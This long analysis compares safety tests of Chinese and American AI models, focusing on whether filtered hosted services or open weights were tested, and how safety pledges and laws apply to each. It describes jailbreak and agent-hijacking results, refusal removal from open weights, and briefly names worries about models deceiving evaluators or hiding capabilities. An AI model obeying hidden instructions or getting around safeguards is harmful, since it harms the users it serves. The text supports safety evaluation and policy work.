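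GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The test did not check accuracy, so detailed but wrong answers would also have counted against GLM-5.2. The other Chinese models answered even more of these questions. Like GLM-5.2, they ran without an added filter, so filters cannot explain why GLM-5.2 did better than they did. Filters may explain part of the American models' lead, because a classifier could have blocked questions that those models would have answered.

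CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 had no filter, so this resistance came from the model itself.

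CAISI could have separated the effect of the American filters from the effect of training by putting its biology questions to the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used for the capability tests. If those versions also refused more often than GLM-5.2, the American models would have the stronger trained refusals, but if the difference in refusal rates disappeared, the filters would account for it.

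CAISI could have run a similar test on the Chinese side by sending the same requests to Z.ai's API. It ran its private copy of GLM-5.2 in FP8, a compressed format that Z.ai itself seems to use for its customers, so the copy probably resembled the hosted model apart from any filters. Comparing the two would have given a fair estimate of what those filters add. For agentic cyber work, they may add very little, since SaferAI reportedly used Z.ai's API and met no refusals.

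#### Reading the two kinds of result together

The capability scores and refusal rates for GLM-5.2 come from the same copy of the model, while those for an American model come from two different configurations. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of building browser exploits, compared with 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The public cannot use that version of Opus 4.8 and may get much less help from the one on sale.

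Based on the two scores, an attacker would get further with GLM-5.2, the weaker model, if the public safeguards took away more than roughly 44 per cent of what Opus 4.8 could otherwise achieve. For Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 per cent, the threshold would be about 63 per cent. These estimates assume that the attacker cannot get around the safeguards and that the safeguards affect easy and hard tasks equally.

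### DeepSeek against an American open-weight model

In September 2025 CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss. Because gpt-oss is open-weight, CAISI could compare downloadable Chinese models with a downloadable American one.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports in its summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. NIST does not give a separate rate for gpt-oss or specify whether it was one of the reference models in this test.

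If gpt-oss was one of four models in a plain average of 8 per cent, its own rate can have been at most 32 per cent, and only if the other three never complied. R1-0528, at 94 per cent in NIST's account, would still be at least 62 points worse. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports a range of 5 to 12 per cent for the American models, which would put the difference above 80 points. Its range for DeepSeek, 95 to 100 per cent, starts just above NIST's 94, so the two accounts may describe slightly different measures.

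A difference that large between two downloadable models would have to come mainly from training. DeepSeek's claim that its filter stops nearly all common jailbreaks could still be true. Its weights could be far easier to misuse than OpenAI's open weights even if its hosted service resisted jailbreaks about as well as an American one.

Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through the companies' APIs. This is probably true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, but it cannot be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. NIST's summary refers only to "DeepSeek models", so readers could easily apply the 94 per cent figure to DeepSeek's app. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

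CAISI published separate capability scores for gpt-oss in a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss (open) | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |

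DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all four benchmarks. It trailed gpt-oss by much smaller margins on the two cyber tests and beat it on the software and science tests. The claim that American models are ahead may therefore hold for the best closed models but not, in some fields, for the American models that anyone can download.

#### Censorship and cost

Testing the weights makes DeepSeek look worse on dangerous requests but may make it look better on political censorship. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. DeepSeek's own service may be more censored, since Lipphardt and colleagues found its API considerably stricter than a local copy of V3-0324 on statements about religion in China.

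Cost comparisons can also mix artifacts. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it ran the weights on its own servers but calculated costs from the developers' prices. V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. A hospital that runs V4 Pro on its own machines to keep patient records private will have different costs, and one that pays DeepSeek's prices uses a service that CAISI did not test.

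### Two comparisons from early 2025

Two of the first safety comparisons appeared within weeks of R1's release. One leaves it uncertain which R1 artifact was tested, and the other documents a clear mismatch between the artifacts it compared.

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and all 50 succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported this as a failure of DeepSeek's "chatbot", which suggests that they tested the app. But ITPro reports that Cisco set every model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to the most conservative setting. Chat apps rarely offer that control, so Cisco more likely used an API, a third-party host or its own copy of the model.

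The result also suggests that no strong filter was active. With its filter on, DeepSeek measured a 4.3 per cent unsafe rate for jailbreaks, which would make 50 successes in a row almost impossible. Even at the unfiltered rate of 85.9 per cent, such a run would happen only about once in 2,000 tries, so Cisco's method was probably also more effective than DeepSeek's jailbreak templates, or its grading less lenient. The result doesn't identify the artifact for certain, because DeepSeek's API may have had little filtering at the time, and a good enough jailbreak could have got past a filter.

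SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists four hosted American models (GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and one with open weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. ITPro lists o1-preview instead of o1. If Cisco tested both R1 and Llama without filters, they were the only matched pair in the test. All the American models resisted at least some of the prompts, but the differences between R1 and the four hosted models could reflect either training or filters.

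#### o3-mini and a model called R1

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, gave both models the same 1,260 unsafe prompts in January 2025. An automated tool had generated three prompts for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five methods of persuasion. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it marked unsafe or unknown. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12.0 per cent) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2 per cent).

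The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 on their own server because their hardware could not hold the full model. DeepSeek had made this version by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. It has about a tenth as many parameters as the full R1, and the result should not be used to describe either the full weights or DeepSeek's service.

The researchers tested a pre-release version of o3-mini through OpenAI's API, as members of its early access programme for safety testing. The API rejected 565 prompts (44.8 per cent) with a policy violation message, and the researchers counted these as safe. They believe a safeguard blocked the prompts before they reached the model, and acknowledge that they therefore assessed OpenAI's whole system, not o3-mini alone.

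o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 15 of the 695 prompts that OpenAI's filter did not block, or 2.2 per cent. To match R1's total of 151, it would have had to answer 136 of the blocked prompts unsafely, or 24 per cent of them, which is 11 times its rate on the prompts that got through. The blocked prompts may have been more dangerous than the rest, but blatant requests can also be easier for a model to refuse. The filter therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the tenfold difference.

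Another estimate comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which Arrieta and colleagues had tested on the same prompts before OpenAI's API blocked requests in this way. Before any checking by hand, the automatic grader marked 59 answers from GPT-4 as unsafe, 79 from GPT-4o and 161 from R1. The R1 version was still between two and three times as likely to give an unsafe answer as these unfiltered models. Both are a generation older than o3-mini, so they are only a rough substitute for an unfiltered o3-mini.

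### The case for a deliberate mismatch

CAISI's choice of artifacts is reasonable if the question is what a malicious user can get. Someone who wants help with an attack will use whichever artifact is easiest to misuse. For GLM-5.2, that can be the downloaded weights, so a filter on Z.ai's service gives little protection against a determined attacker with enough computing power to run them. For Opus 4.8, the attacker has to use a service that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. On this view, adding a filter to GLM-5.2 to make the comparison symmetrical would test a protection that an attacker can avoid.

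But the same argument would require CAISI to test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, since an attacker can download or make one. CAISI tested no such copy and describes its results as a lower bound for this reason. The argument would also require including gpt-oss and other American open-weight models in the comparison, since an attacker can download those too. The American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests were all closed, so the results support a claim only about leading hosted American models.

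The defence doesn't work for agent hijacking, because the victim chooses the model, not the attacker. If a hospital's software assistant runs on DeepSeek's API, an email with hidden instructions reaches the model through DeepSeek's service, and any protections in that service apply. NIST reports that agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using the leading American models. That is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between running DeepSeek's weights itself and paying for an American service, but it may be wrong for one that would use DeepSeek's API.

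The main objection to a mismatched test is that it includes an American company's filters but leaves out a Chinese company's, so it does not compare the developers' efforts. DeepSeek could double the effectiveness of its filter without changing its score. The result also gives little guidance on what to improve, because a poor score could mean either that the developer trained the model badly or that it trained the model as well as its rivals did and then released the weights.

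The defence and the objection are both sound because they concern different questions. CAISI's results are good evidence of what people can obtain, but poor evidence of how hard Z.ai or DeepSeek tried to make a safe model.

### Choosing a pair of artifacts

The most suitable pair depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Chinese artifact | American artifact |
|---|---|---|
| What can a malicious user get through prompts alone? | The least protected copy on offer, usually the unaltered weights | The same: the public service if the model is closed, the weights if it is open |
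| Whose trained refusals are stronger? | Unaltered weights | Unaltered open weights, or a closed model with its filters off |
| Which company's service is safer to use? | The developer's app or API | The same kind of interface from the American developer |
| How much could the model help if it never refused? | Altered weights | Altered weights, or a closed model with its filters off and its refusals removed |
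| Which system should a hospital deploy? | The exact system it would deploy, with its own filters | The same |

Outsiders can compare the trained refusals of Chinese and American models only if the American model is open or its developer cooperates. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

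Even when a comparison includes only open-weight models, they can differ greatly in size. Cisco's list ranges from a Google model with one billion parameters to DeepSeek V3.1, which is hundreds of times larger. In a separate test of four versions of gpt-oss, Cisco found that a model's size predicted its resistance to attack better than whether it was built for safety work. A difference in results between a small American model and a large Chinese one may therefore have little to do with either developer's attitude to safety.

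Comparing two hosted services is easier to arrange, but the interface and settings have to match. An American app should not be compared with a Chinese API whose stronger filter is off by default. Any comparison of hosted services also goes out of date as soon as either company changes its filters.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know what the testers ran. For each model, a report should state:

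- the artifact, who ran it, the exact model version and the dates of the test
- which filters were on, including any optional setting such as DeepSeek's "safety_check", and whether the tester knows this or has assumed it
- the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the temperature and the numerical precision
- any special access, such as a test version or an account with safeguards switched off
- the number of attempts at each prompt, and whether the testers chose the best jailbreak separately for each model
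- who or what graded the answers, and whether the grader saw the model's reasoning
- separate counts of harmful answers, safe answers, refusals by the model, blocks by a filter and failed calls, with an explanation of how the main score treats each.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment meets most of these requirements. It specifies the servers, the precision and the state of the safeguards for each kind of test, and it explains how CAISI selected the jailbreaks. Its measure for the agentic tasks is less informative. It counts the messages a model completes before it refuses or is blocked, so for an American model the count does not show whether the model or the filter ended the work.

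Arrieta and colleagues published the number of blocked prompts, so a reader can also calculate an upper limit on o3-mini's unsafe rate without OpenAI's filter. That limit is 46 per cent, and it assumes that the model would have answered every blocked prompt unsafely, which is very unlikely.

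## What the pledges and rules apply to

Several Chinese AI companies have pledged to test their models before offering them to the public, and laws in Europe and China impose further duties. Whether a company has kept its pledge depends on whether the pledge covers the hosted service, the downloadable weights, or both. Most of these pledges and laws were written without this distinction in mind, and their wording often leaves unclear which they cover.

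### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release named Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai, as the signatory from China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) confirms that it was the only one. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original sixteen. More organisations joined later, according to a 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) discussed the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI in connection with the commitments on the same day, so they were probably among the additions.

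*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, is voluntary, and most of its clauses apply to "models or systems" without distinguishing between the two. A company can therefore argue that it has met a clause by making its hosted system safe, and a critic can reply that the clause also covers the model.

Clause I requires a risk assessment "before deploying that model or system". The commitments define frontier AI but not deployment, so it is unclear whether uploading weights to Hugging Face counts. The rest of the clause suggests it should. The assessment has to consider the context of deployment, how well the safeguards work, and "foreseeable use and misuse", which includes somebody removing the refusals from a popular open model.

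Clause II requires companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Clause IV, the strongest promise, commits them not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. This covers offering a model in any form. But each company sets its own thresholds and may define them by safeguards or deployment context as well as by capability, so the same model could be below the threshold as a hosted service and above it as a download.

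The text mentions weights only twice, both times as something to protect from theft. Clause III calls for security controls for "unreleased model weights", and the introduction has a similar line about proprietary and unreleased weights. No clause covers the safety of weights that a company has decided to publish.

The definition of frontier AI also limits the pledge to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In the summer of 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On a strict reading, a leading Chinese open model could therefore fall outside the commitments. But that reading would exempt almost every company not in the lead, which can hardly have been the intention.

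### The Chinese industry pledge

The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, launched its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, and far more of the relevant companies signed them. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. Two others are hard to recognize because the company names are translated literally. "DeepQuest" appears to be DeepSeek, and "Xiyu" is MiniMax. Moonshot is not on the list.

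This pledge does mention open release. The table gives the deciding words of each commitment and the artifact they cover.

| Commitment | Deciding words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk management | "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | The release of weights |
| II. Testing | "prior to their release or update" | The model, at launch and at each update |
| III. Data security | "Encrypt operational data" | Mainly the hosted service |
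| IV. Infrastructure | "software and hardware used in AI system deployments" | The servers behind a hosted service |
| V. Transparency | "model documentation, service agreements" | Documentation for either form, agreements for the service |
| VI. Research | "frontier applications such as agents" | No particular artifact |

The first commitment is the only one in either pledge that directly addresses publishing weights. It does not specify which measures are appropriate, so a developer could satisfy it with a month of tests on altered copies of the model or with a paragraph of advice in its documentation.

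Under the second commitment, companies promise tests by specialists who try to make the model misbehave. But for large models, it gives priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance. It does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could keep the commitment without testing whether its model helps with either.

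A revised version followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Secrss (2025) published the full text in Chinese and English. The revision keeps the clauses on open source and testing, adds a promise of international cooperation, and calls on companies to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. The announcement mentions signatory companies but does not name them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, said it would put the revised pledge into practice through disclosure and testing.

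The Chinese wording is slightly more precise than the English. The English refers to "open-source initiatives", while the Chinese uses 开源时 ("when open-sourcing"), which ties the safety measures to the moment of release. General support for safe open-source projects would therefore not be enough.

### A promise to test before deployment

Suppose a developer promises to test its models before deployment. It offers a model through its API on 10 July and publishes the weights on 14 August. In June, its testers send jailbreaks to the hosted service with the filter on. If the model behaves like R1, they record an unsafe rate of about 4 per cent, while the rate for the copy that anyone can download in August is about 86 per cent. It is unclear whether the developer has kept its promise.

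On a narrow reading, the developer tested the model before deployment, because there is only one model and its deployment began on 10 July, after the tests. On a broader reading, the developer deployed the model twice and never tested what it released the second time.

The broader reading fits clause I of the Seoul commitments better, because the assessment has to cover the safeguards and the context of deployment, and both changed in August. The June test covered the filtered service, so it would be hard to call it an assessment of the download's foreseeable misuse.

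The Chinese text of the pledge requires tests before a company releases or publishes (*fabu*) a model, and uses a separate term for open-sourcing it. A company could argue that the July launch was the release, so the testing promise applied only then. On that reading, it would still have to take "appropriate" measures under the first commitment when it published the weights in August, but not necessarily test again. But if the weights were a newer version than the one on the API, the promise to test before an update would also apply.

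The developer could satisfy both readings by testing the bare weights once, in June, including a copy with the refusals removed. The result would also hold for the August release as long as the weights do not change. Testing only the service cannot satisfy both readings.

Z.ai seems to have done separate checks for the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that it also warned organisations about vulnerabilities before the release.

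### The companies' own frameworks

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework sets out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them, so it could settle which artifact a promise covers. Z.ai missed the deadline. In December 2025, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had no public safety framework, although Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not made the Seoul promise, so they did not breach it.

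The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated fuller frameworks, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The index also criticises them for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

Among the main Chinese developers, the closest equivalent is the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI. It is much more specific than either pledge because it calls for tests under hostile fine-tuning. However, it makes recommendations for developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to withholding a model that fails.

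Concordia AI had earlier worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, on the similarly named Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025. The framework analyses a threat by where a model is deployed, who might misuse it and which capability would make the harm possible. Under this approach, weights that pose an acceptable risk behind a monitored service can pose an unacceptable one when offered for download. The laboratory publishes its own models, but neither it nor Concordia AI is one of the main commercial developers, and the framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

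### European duties for models

The EU's AI Act is binding and regulates models separately from the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model falls under the Act whether its provider offers it through an API or as a download. The duties also apply to providers outside the EU that place a model on the European market, including Chinese companies that publish weights there.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. In the example above, the developer could have all four duties in July and only the last two from 14 August, when the weights come out.

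The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. Providers of these models must run tests that include adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. According to a recital of the Act, early notice is especially important for models due for open release, because the necessary measures may be harder to take after release.

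ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can contest that presumption, but unless it succeeds, it must test the model even if it releases it under an open licence.

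These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The European rules can require a developer to consider altered copies of a model before release, but they place no comparable duty on most people who make those copies. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration takes only a tiny fraction of that.

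### Chinese guidance and standards

China's binding rules on generative AI, such as the Interim Measures, mainly concern services offered to the public. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee prepares under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, has a wider scope. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the latest version dates from 14 September 2026. That version warns of models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities or get around safeguards, and that weak monitoring or isolation could let an agent act outside its intended limits.

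Some of these dangers, such as hidden capabilities, come from the model and are present in every copy. Others depend on the software around it. The framework is guidance. It imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that The Indian Express reported in October. A company that publishes the weights of a highly capable model does not violate the framework by skipping a test.

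Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. According to the article, Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems. Rules on reuse could cover third-party hosts and companies that fine-tune downloaded models, which the two pledges cover only if they have signed.

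Ding and Anderson report that in early November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. This work is at an early stage, and even a finished standard might not be compulsory, because many Chinese standards are recommendations.

### The export proposal

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls that would treat a hosted service and a set of weights very differently. The proposal, Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. Companies would be barred from exporting six of these and would need a licence to export the other 17.

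One of the restricted entries covers the core technology of large models, including weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and source code. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it is among the top ten in the world on a recognised measure.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The third condition is very broad. The ranking can be for general performance, heavy use, training efficiency or safety, so a company could need an export licence because its model is one of the safest in the world.

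The accounts differ on whether the conditions apply together or separately. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) applies the parameter threshold to models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak could harm national security or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training on such data as a separate ground for restriction. Fewer models would need a licence under the newspaper's reading.

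The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves China. The Ministry of Commerce explained the distinction in answers to journalists, which IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Route abroad | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, app, web chat or other online service | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Not a technology export |
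| Installation in the company's own cloud overseas | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Other local installation overseas | An export that needs a licence |
| Publication of the weights | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

In the earlier example, the July API launch would not need a licence, but the August weight release would if the model met a threshold. The proposal therefore makes releasing weights a separate legal event, which neither pledge clearly does.

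But it is a weak safety check. The ministry says automatic licensing would let companies export almost as soon as they file, which leaves little time for a review, and none of the published conditions is a safety test. If the main purpose were to prevent misuse, it would also be odd to require an ordinary licence for handing the weights to one foreign company but only an automatic one for giving them to everybody. That makes more sense if the main purpose is to keep control of valuable technology while still supporting open source.

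The outright bans are more closely connected to safety. They cover AI tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). An automatic licence would not help a company publish a prohibited technology. It is less clear when such a ban would apply to a general model that can write malicious code among many other things.

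None of these controls is final. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the controls take effect, because weights that are already public would not be covered.

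One part, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register the listed technologies with the ministry before transferring them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example. Akin considers it unsettled which activities need registration, and companies seem to be registering open releases to be safe. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a claim by a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and overseas licensing, within a week of the announcement. Registration gives the ministry a record of what is leaving the country but does not require approval.

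### What outsiders can check

SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers, from 2021 to 15 September 2026, to find out how often they publish safety results. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, the researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent of the total. The result was available at or before launch for only nine releases, or 1.1 per cent of the total. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

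A result counted only if it was specific and concerned a named model. It could cover harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or other subjects. A general statement that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count. Arab48 adds that the total includes 116 research models, and that the researchers did not extend a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. This makes the percentage lower than it would be if they had counted families of models. SemiAnalysis itself warns against ranking the companies by percentage, because they name and divide their releases differently.

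Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, are among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments, directly or through a subsidiary. Signatories promise to test models before release but not to publish the results, so they may have run many tests in private. The count shows that the public can rarely check whether companies keep the promise, but it does not show that any company broke it. The Indian Express's account includes no American figure for comparison.

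It is even harder to learn whether a company tested an app, an API or the weights. SemiAnalysis recorded whether each release's weights were available, but this does not show what the company tested. Neither press account specifies what was tested for the 31 results. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives results with and without the filter, which is what a reader would need, but it appeared months after the model.

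CAICT could fill part of the gap, since it promised to verify the pledge through testing. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably did worse. Most of the results were anonymous, so a hospital choosing between Qwen and GLM could not have identified those two.

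## Whether a pledge should be judged by the service or by the weights

A promise to test a model before deployment can look kept or broken depending on whether critics judge the hosted service, the weights, or the decision to publish the weights. Each choice has supporters among companies, officials or researchers, but most of them were discussing regulation or test methods rather than how to interpret a pledge.

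### The case for the hosted service

A developer can filter, monitor and quickly correct its own service, but not a copy of the model on somebody else's server. It seems unfair to blame a company for what it cannot prevent. China's Interim Measures divide responsibility in much the same way, by placing duties on whoever offers a service to the public. DeepSeek's researchers similarly advise anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a filter.

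A critic can object that the developer had full control of the weights until it published them, and that it cannot use the loss of control as an excuse because it chose to give it up. A defender can reply that publishing a model doesn't make a company answerable for everything people do with it. A criminal who removes a model's refusals and attacks a hospital has made two further decisions, and he is to blame for the attack. The defender is right about the attack, but a promise to assess risks in advance concerns what the company could foresee, and any developer of a popular open model can foresee that somebody will remove its refusals.

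Anthropic and DeepSeek can be treated equally if each company answers for whatever it makes available to the public. Claude would then be tested as a hosted service, which is all that most people could misuse because the public cannot get its weights. DeepSeek would be tested on both its service and its open weights. Some argue that judging DeepSeek by an unfiltered copy penalises it for being open, since nobody marks Anthropic down for what a thief could do with stolen weights. A defender of this view might add that closed weights can be stolen too, and that the Seoul commitments treat theft as a risk. That is a reason to test the weights of closed models as well as those of open ones.

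Defenders also point out that companies deploying the weights can add their own filters, using tools such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Critics object that someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't install one. Defenders reply that most users aren't criminals, and that much everyday harm reaches people through products that companies run. If a homework helper gives a child advice on self-harm, the company behind it chose the protections and can improve them. This reply works for that kind of harm, and the developer's own service is a reasonable place to judge the developer on it. The reply doesn't work for ransomware, because the person running the model wants the harmful answer.

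### The case for the weights

Judging the weights makes more sense if a pledge is meant to prevent deliberate misuse. Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. CAISI tests Chinese open models as bare downloads because that is what a self-hosting user would have. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best available. He expected them to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so he also had a commercial reason to object.

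The first premise is that publishing weights is the developer's own act. One objection is that the Chinese government influences the decision. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). But this was encouragement rather than a requirement, and Alibaba withheld its flagship model's weights four months later.

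The second premise is that nobody can undo the act. Z.ai acknowledged when it launched GLM-5.3 that it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public, Axios reports. A later copy of Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. (Download counts can include the same person several times.)

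One counterargument is that the danger of any single release fades once stronger open models are available, so recalling an old one would achieve little. This is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks, where defenders patch old flaws and attackers move to better tools. It is much less persuasive for biology and chemistry, because a working recipe for a nerve agent doesn't go out of date. Even for cyberattacks, the first months matter most, since defenders have had the least time to prepare.

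The third premise is that a misuser will choose the least protected form of a model, so only that form's safety matters. A critic can reply that misusers also care about price and effort, and that few people own a machine that can run a model as large as Kimi K3. A supporter can answer that misusers can rent such a machine or use a third-party host without a filter. This is a factual dispute, and there is some evidence on it.

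A last objection is that judging a pledge by the weights is too strict. Users can remove the refusals from nearly any open model, so nearly all would fail a test on altered copies, and a safety pledge would become a promise never to publish weights. Supporters can answer this by judging altered copies on what they can do, since a model that refuses nothing poses little danger if it contains little information about weapons. Refusal rates would then matter much less, and the question would be whether the developer should have published a model with those abilities.

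### Which artifact attackers use

R1's results show how much depends on the third premise. With a jailbreak attached, R1 gave unsafe answers 4.3 per cent of the time behind DeepSeek's filter and 85.9 per cent without it. If a share *q* of harmful requests goes to the filtered service and the rest to unfiltered copies, the overall unsafe rate in per cent is

4.3*q* + 85.9(1 − *q*)

If nine in ten harmful requests go to the service, the overall rate of unsafe answers is 12.5 per cent, almost three times the service's own rate. The remaining tenth produces more than two thirds of the unsafe answers. To keep the overall rate below 10 per cent, at least 93 per cent of harmful requests would have to go to the service.

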